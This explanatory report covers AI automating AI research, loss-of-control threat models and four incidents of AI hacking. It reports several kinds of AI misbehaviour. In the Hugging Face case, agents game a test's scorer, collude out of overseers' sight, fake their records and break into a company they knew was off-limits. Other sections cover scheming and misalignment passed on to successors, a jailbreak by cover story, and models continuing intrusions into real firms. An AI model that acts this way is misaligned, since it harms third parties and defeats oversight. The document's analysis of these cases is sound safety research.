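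Most technologies help to improve themselves in a similar way. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask when the loop produces a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no people, computing power or other outside inputs.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that when A doubles, training a model to a given level takes half the computing power. Let C be the capability of the AI. The speed of progress is the amount by which A rises in a year. Three elasticities connect these quantities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same:

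- s is the response of the speed of progress to A, with the same researchers and the same AI.
- r is the response of the speed of progress to C.
- k is the response of C to A.

In these symbols, which are simpler than the original ones, the acceleration sustains itself if:

s + r × k > 1

The first term shows whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder, and the product r × k is the strength of the loop through AI. The threshold is 1 because it concerns percentage growth. If A doubles and the yearly gain in A also doubles, the growth rate stays the same.

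Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 0.4 and r × k is 0.3, for a total of 0.7. If the first doubling of A takes 12 months, the next two take about 15 and 18 months, so growth in A slows. If r × k is 0.8 instead, the total is 1.2, and the three doublings take 12, about 10.5 and about 9 months.

Even fully automated AI research can slow down if each discovery makes the next one much harder. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady growth has required ever more research effort. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't necessarily follow from building a machine that can design better machines, though the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. On the other hand, acceleration could start while people still do part of the work.

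To estimate roughly where AI stood, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that efficiency and research effort, meaning people and computing power together, had each been tripling every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises about seven points when efficiency triples. For the next tripling to come just as quickly without extra people or computers, AI alone would have to triple research effort, so each point on the index would have to add about 15% to that effort.

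The actual figure was probably lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% per point, so tripling efficiency would less than double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9% is an average, and they believe the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

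### Computing power, experiments and harder ideas

Developing new algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. A model that suggests ten times as many ideas helps much less if the company can only test the same number. They cite one attempt to measure how far better thinking can replace experiments, but it was inconclusive, so this remains unknown.

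Experiments also take time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. If researchers need a three-month training run to find out whether an idea works, thinking faster cannot shorten that wait. A long delay would give people more time to notice and react, even if the self-improvement loop were strong enough to sustain itself.

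A third limit is the shifting bottleneck already seen in cyber attacks, where speeding up one stage leaves the slower stages to limit the overall speed. If training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, making one a hundred times as efficient only about doubles overall efficiency. Progress then stalls unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and from inside the company it could look just like the start of an explosion.

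Some better algorithms may also help only on larger computers, or need data that the company doesn't have. Money can relieve such shortages, because a company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips. This creates a second feedback loop through the economy, though building data centres and chip factories takes much longer than changing software.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how independently its model Claude works on AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. It collaborated closely or led on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

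To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026 and arranged them in a tree with 542 entries, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the two may share blind spots. The index measures how independently Claude works, not how fast research proceeds. If the 26% stood for researchers' time and that time fell to zero, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

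Anthropic also reported that each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on research output. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives an increase in total output of √8, or about 2.8 times, and he argued that all such models imply more than a twofold increase. Others at METR disagreed. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, but people who can produce code with little effort may write a lot of it for ideas that fail. Checking the code also takes time, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

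Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. In a METR (2025) trial, software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed they were working faster. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey to argue that the danger from automated research was low. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it is fully automated.

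OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

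Results varied widely around those averages. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff, which, taken literally, means that 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them. In answer to a separate question, they said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power.

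虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's self-improvement index, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published all the tasks or how it weights them. A model can also be useful in research without making its successor better at the next round of improvement.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

All these figures concern the help AI gives. METR looked at whether the models themselves were improving faster. From mid-August to late October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interview staff. METR published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the central finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval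 1.5 to 2.8).

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that figure. If both central estimates are right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one.

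The measurement has several weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in general, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That concern is reasonable, but without the evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the point they most want to check.

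Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points to the timing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and an intelligence explosion is one of the promises of the AI boom. Anthropic also had a reason to prefer a low figure. It had set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and planned to have stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. It said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point, as Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

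METR's results make that conclusion doubtful. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's estimate is so close to twofold, and its range so wide, that the data alone are not enough to settle the question. The estimate also includes unreleased models, whereas the estimate of 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 did not.

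A twofold pace also does not prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout and the condition concerns what would happen if it stopped growing. A better test is how much each new model adds. Staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled, the loop would pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold as long as the newer model was less than about 4.5 index points better. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and faster work by individuals does not necessarily mean faster research across the company.

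### Agents left alone with a research question

Independent researchers have tested whether AI can do research without a person to guide it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

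The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave both papers clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like the human authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws in the design, the agents added caveats instead of running better experiments. They finished with more than half their budget unused. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went much the same way.

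Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But a different kind of test had a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human paper that the models had not seen. The attempts were scored automatically, which leaves less room for a grader's taste, and the best achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement.

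AI does far better when someone else has defined the goal. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging. These results are compatible with METR's. Staff told METR that research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied lacked the judgement to choose good questions and abandon bad ideas. A person can supply that judgement and still gain a great deal from an assistant that does the engineering. Anthropic's unreleased models may also have better judgement than the ones outsiders tested.

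### From automated research to loss of control

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how faster progress might lead to loss of control. In its scenario, a company uses an AI system to help build that system's successors. The system has goals the company did not intend, hides them, and passes them on. The successors are more capable, so the company may be unable to regain control by the time it discovers the problem. The map covers only routes in which the AI carries out the harmful steps itself.

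Apollo states three conditions: the company uses the system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is misaligned and inclined to scheme (covertly pursue its own goals). Anthropic and OpenAI clearly meet the first condition. The second is partly met, since current agents can do much of the engineering, though Apollo doesn't specify one level of ability that would be enough. Apollo also doesn't assume that the system acts perfectly or always escapes detection.

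The third condition is the least certain. Apollo notes that a scheming system would by definition try to conceal its intentions, so a company could use one without knowing it. That is a good reason to look carefully, but a lack of evidence for scheming is not evidence that it is happening. Evidence that a misaligned system would pass its misalignment to a successor is also weak. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* mentions that an AI system might do this by sabotaging alignment experiments or poisoning the training of later models. Apollo drew its map from existing threat scenarios and descriptions and from its own expertise, and its announcement describes no real case of a system passing its goals to a successor like this.

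A system would also have to get past the company's monitoring. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automatic monitors checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of the most serious. Nobody could read everything so many agents do, so human oversight depends on whether the automatic systems pick out the records that most need human review.

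### Does this ability outweigh all the others?

Some people think that AI doing AI research creates a self-sustaining loop of improvement. If they are right, a model's low score for persuasion or biology gives little reassurance, because its successors could gain those abilities within months. Zvi expects roughly this, and notes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks. In July 2026, senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement, reproduced by Jack Clark, that warned of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

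Others expect AI to remain just another productivity tool for researchers, like compilers and cloud computing. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, found both expectations among experts at a workshop on the subject. Sceptics can point to the poor results of unsupervised agents, the computing power experiments need, and the long history of ideas becoming harder to find. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed the published research and concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

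If METR is right, the gain is no longer "ordinary", since few tools have doubled the pace of a field's leading company within a year. But a doubled pace is not enough to show that this ability outweighs all others. The gains must also continue as ideas get harder and extend to the other dangerous abilities.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become much better at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. Much of hacking belongs in the first group, because an attack on a test machine either works or fails. Persuasion and laboratory work take longer to test because they depend on how people, cells and equipment respond. In the blackout scenario, a narrow acceleration could therefore make the break-in far easier within months but leave the conversation with the engineer almost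 as hard as before.

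## Incidents in which several abilities worked together

The blackout remains hypothetical, but AI systems have already used some of the abilities it needs together against real targets. Researchers and companies have documented four such episodes in some detail: an espionage campaign that used Claude, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, intrusions by Claude into three organisations, and a British government test that reached the live internet. The episodes can be compared by which abilities the systems combined, what people or a faulty set-up supplied, what was missing for a larger harm, and what stopped them.

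### Espionage with people in charge

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that a group it links to the Chinese state was using Claude to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Claude searched for weaknesses, exploited them, moved through the networks with stolen credentials and sorted the data it took by intelligence value. It could also resume work on a target after several days without needing an operator to brief it again.

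Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, but the group kept control of the important decisions. People chose the targets, approved the move from searching to breaking in, and decided which data to keep. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. This is close to the case described earlier, in which an intelligence agency's officers plan the operation and the AI system carries it out.

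The campaign also involved persuasion, but here people persuaded the model. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually. A safeguard that checks each request separately can miss such an attack, much as a regulator with three separate thresholds can miss a dangerous combination.

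Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The sustained activity eventually exposed the group, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts over the following ten days and notified affected organisations. The spying may have continued, because the group had apparently passed some of its access to other teams.

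### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody ordered the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must use a specific software weakness to break into a program and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment, and left out the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the agents' full ability.

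Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

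The trouble began with 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no model had ever solved, according to OpenAI. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service from which they all fetched software. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

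Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, around a tenth of all those made while it was active, and other agents delegated parts of their own work. The agents adopted conventions for claiming jobs and vetoing risky steps. Some recruited agents that had little time left, urging them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances but would inform the others. The coordination was uneven. For example, one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none, and went ahead.

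Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine their records and fail any agent that had obtained the flag without solving the task. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to get clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI says instead that they were looking for solutions to the tasks, and Fortune (2026) had reported much the same in July. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible and could generate the flags without solving them.

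The agents broke into another company's systems because they misunderstood the test. The scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The agents began with credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally left exposed online, then exploited weaknesses in the company's systems. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of its infrastructure, and they downloaded four private code repositories. When the attack began, 533 agents had been using the message board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them took part, although METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* singled out one agent that judged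 the attack malicious and refused to join.

The agents also used deception. They developed ways to make their records show one command while they ran another, and METR found small trials of this in about 7% of the records. The agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to mislead people. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's finding and OpenAI's statement are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

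Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July, and connected it with Hugging Face a day later.

The keys and code that the agents had left in the shared service remained there after the agents were shut down. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found them and used them to regain administrator access to the service. The later agents could therefore use the earlier agents' work even though none of the earlier agents had copied itself.

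### Real targets mistaken for simulated ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. In each of the six, Claude's task was to find a flag in a simulated network. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

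In four of the runs, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. It needed an account, which required an email address, and it thought that getting an email address required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that let it sign up. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials gave the model further access. Early in the run, the model had correctly reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack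 if the internet connection was real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It then found that the machine had no connection to the exercise, inferred that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the episodes closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because the model continued after the misunderstanding had cleared up, but it is reasonable for the other two models. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence of this.

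None of these intrusions required exceptional hacking, since Claude got in through basic faults such as weak passwords. Mythos 5 did damage because it mistook the real world for a test, whereas the usual worry about situational awareness is that a model will recognise a test. A model with better situational awareness might have stopped sooner, as the research model did, though the Opus 4.7 case shows that recognising a real target is not enough to make a model stop.

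### AISI's test on the live internet

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI's agents made 122 attempts at the institute's hacking challenges. The agents had internet access by design, and AISI's *Incident Report* says some of their safety filters were off. Cyber Daily reports that in ten of the attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

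*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a publicly developed software project and created fake identities to press the person in charge to approve it. The agents combined hacking with deception and persuasion, as GPT-6 Astra later did in AISI's simulation. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

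AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and ended the tests. The agents had by then been active for up to three days, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet, an easily corrected omission that Out-Law lists as a contributing factor. Clear limits might have helped, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face put great effort into getting round clear instructions about which weakness to use.

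The table compares the four cases. The column on what was missing is our judgement, because no investigation tested what would have happened otherwise.

| Case | Abilities combined | Supplied by people or the set-up | Missing for a larger harm | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Hacking, work over several days, analysis of stolen data | Targets, approval of key steps, a cover story, ready-made tools | Reliable results; operators who wanted to cause damage | Anthropic detected it and banned the accounts |
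| Hugging Face | Hacking, coordination, recruitment, faking of records | Unsolvable tasks, a shared service, long running times, no hacking filters, exposed credentials | A goal beyond passing the test | Most agents stopped for an unknown reason; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Hacking, improvisation, attempts to get money | Accidental internet access, false instructions, weakly secured targets | A goal beyond finding the flag; money | The registry removed the package after about an hour; one model stopped itself; no reported intervention in the first case |
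| AISI's live test | Hacking, false identities, persuasion | Internet access, some filters off, no stated limits | Success in any of the attempts | AISI noticed the data transfers and ended the tests |

In the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the agents' narrow goals limited the damage more than any safeguard did. The agents at Hugging Face stopped exploring parts of its network that held no information about the scorer. Someone who wanted to destroy data could have done much more harm with the same access. However, these cases are only partly comparable to the blackout, because a grid's control computers are harder to reach than a website that processes strangers' files, and two or three days of access is far less than a month.

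### Whether a capability list would have predicted the Hugging Face attack

Someone using a list of dangerous capabilities could have predicted part of the incident. Hacking, deception and long-horizon planning are all among Shevlane and colleagues' nine capabilities, and OpenAI was running the test because it already considered hacking dangerous. Some lists also include forms of coordination. Bengio and colleagues count delegating tasks among agentic capabilities, and the European Code of Practice includes collusion with other AI systems among its propensities. But a threshold normally applies to one model's score, which testers usually get from agents working alone.

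A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can leave out. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way through any one of them. An agent working alone then completes all three about once in eight million attempts (0.005³). If 700 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about one in 11,400. If they share every discovery, only one agent has to find a way through each step before all of them can attempt the next. The chance that at least one of them gets through a given step is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%, so the group has about a 91% chance of completing all three.

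Real agents would gain less than this, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. But the attack followed the pattern. One agent found the exposed credentials and, a day later, a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent confirmed the method and posted it, and a third gained the ability to run commands. METR believes the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a long time. METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

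A test of a single agent would also not have shown how the set-up affected the models' behaviour. After the attack, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These are OpenAI's own preliminary figures, but they suggest that the same model can be dangerous in one setting and fairly safe in another, even if its hacking skill is unchanged. Agents were also more likely to join the message board the longer OpenAI let them work.

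The research model responsible for most of the attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. During one of its training runs, serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed the records afterwards. Checking for collusion during training might therefore have revealed a warning sign that could not be seen in hacking scores.

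OpenAI also had plainer warnings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour emerged in May, more than two months before the breach, when agents began leaving notes for one another. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff on duty traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the weakness it knew about, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

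OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though a monitor is easier to design after the event it is meant to catch. An alert would have helped only if staff had stopped the test, which they had decided not to do in June.

Before July, a careful reader of the lists could have expected OpenAI's agents to be able to break into a company, but to expect this attack, the reader would also have needed to know about the unsolvable tasks, the shared service and the alert that no one acted on. One of the outside investigators titled a personal essay about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Some of that surprise was avoidable. Testers could give a large group of agents a shared workspace and a few impossible tasks, then compare the group's behavior with that of a single agent.

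### How often, and how much worse

The Hugging Face case shows that AI hacking, planning and coordination can work together on a real company's network, outside a designed test. But the four cases provide almost no basis for estimating how often such incidents happen. Anthropic found intrusions in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one in 12. The rates differ nearly two-thousandfold, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, across many kinds of test. AISI also counted failed attempts, in a test where the agents had internet access throughout, and none of the actions it found would have met Anthropic's criterion.

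There are probably further cases that nobody has found. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, and the company discovered it only by searching its records in July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing. But all three episodes of 2026 began in hacking tests where safeguards were switched off and the model had been told to attack something, so they are weak evidence of how AI systems behave in ordinary office work.

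The cases also do not establish that larger harms will follow. METR and OpenAI agreed that the investigation would not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine that question and to trace misbehaviour back to the training that reinforced it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own technical report, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was rather cautious. He was describing what the agents were trying to do that weekend, and agents with a different goal might have been less careful.

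### Who has checked the accounts

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the organisations whose models or tests caused them. Anthropic wrote the account of the espionage campaign, and it can see only how people use Claude, so it could not follow anything the group did with other AI systems. Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about an outside review of its three intrusions, which would include all the records.

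The attack on Hugging Face has the best independent support. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents, and the companies then found that they had traced some of the same stolen credentials. Out-Law mentions commentators who suspected that the incidents were a stunt to advertise how powerful the models are, but Hugging Face's earlier announcement makes that hard to believe in this case.

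METR and Redwood's investigation had limited independence. OpenAI set the period, approved the questions, and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They needed the models because the records were far too long for three people to read. The agents they used ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the investigators' agents had deliberately misled it. One reader on LessWrong argued that companies should have to give outside investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident.

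AISI had built neither of the models it tested, so it had less reason than their developers to play down what the models did. But it was also reporting on a test its own staff had designed.

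## What capability lists leave out: surroundings, institutions and many systems at once

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its models' instructions and software. The models then became far less inclined to attack infrastructure, although they were no worse at hacking. *SysAdmin* tested seven leading models on more ordinary work, using 2,800 maintenance tasks on a simulated computer, and checked whether they took anything beyond what the job required, such as permanent access for themselves. Some instructions included a threat to terminate the model if it failed too many tests. After correcting for mistakes by the AI systems that graded the records, the paper estimated power-seeking rates between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. These rates are encouraging for computer maintenance, but they are weak evidence of how the same models would behave in a bank or a control room.

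### What a system is connected to

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, starts from a model's surroundings rather than its capabilities and propensities. Stix and colleagues write that a framework based on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", but that experts don't agree enough on the details for officials to use one. Researchers disagree, for example, on whether a system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication and adaptation can lead to loss of control. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was whether a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was whether AI had made progress substantially faster, so a model could meet one threshold without meeting the other. Stix and colleagues also found no agreed way to account for several abilities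 that add to one another's danger.

They therefore recommend three things that officials and companies can control without settling those disputes:

- The deployment context is the combination of a task and the place where the system does it. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a very different context from one that helps the same army select targets.
- Affordances matter because even a system that writes excellent emails cannot send any unless someone connects it to an email service.
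- Permissions can be narrower than affordances. A company might let a system read a social media site but not publish anything there.

This approach works like an inability argument, except that it relies on a missing connection rather than a missing ability. The operator doesn't have to prove that the model lacks a hidden ability and can instead check a network connection, which is much easier.

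A capable system may be able to weaken the limits its surroundings place on it. It might break into a computer to gain permissions that nobody granted, or persuade someone to grant them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities for future systems. Since they wrote, models have completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack, so restrictions that exist only in software now offer less protection. A power grid with no physical connection to the model would still be much safer.

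Restrictions also make systems less useful. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military competition to push AI into riskier work with wider access, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". At that point, some system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. A threat model that requires a hostile propensity would miss malfunctions.

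Stix and colleagues speculate that most paths from that state eventually lead to loss of control. This depends on whether the danger falls over time. A constant 1% chance each year adds up to about 39% over 50 years. If better safeguards halve the yearly chance every ten years, the total over the same period is about 18%, and it would never approach certainty. Stix and colleagues don't estimate any of these probabilities, so their conclusion isn't a forecast, but it is a reason to keep improving safeguards.

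### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Cutting a connection works when someone knows which connection is dangerous. Engineers in aviation and other industries have learned that a system can be unsafe even when every part of it works. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. As it descended, its legs unfolded as planned. The movement shook sensors in the feet, which sent a brief signal to the computer, as designed. The computer treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines, also as specified. The lander fell and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour, although an engineer who checked each part for faults would have found none.

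System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems in advance by treating safety as a control problem. In the lander's case, the computer could control the engines, but its estimate of the lander's position was wrong. The fault trees described earlier usually trace an accident back through parts that failed, so they can easily miss a harmful combination of parts that worked as designed.

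*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains how to apply the method to AI. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous if nobody gives it, if someone gives it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they look for reasons each of these might happen.

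The blackout can illustrate the third question. Suppose the grid company has an emergency command that reliably disconnects its AI system. An operator sees a strange instruction, asks a manager for approval to use the command, as the rules require, and gets it after 20 minutes. By then the system has cut power to half the country. The command worked and both people did what they were supposed to do, but the approval procedure was too slow to stop the system in time.

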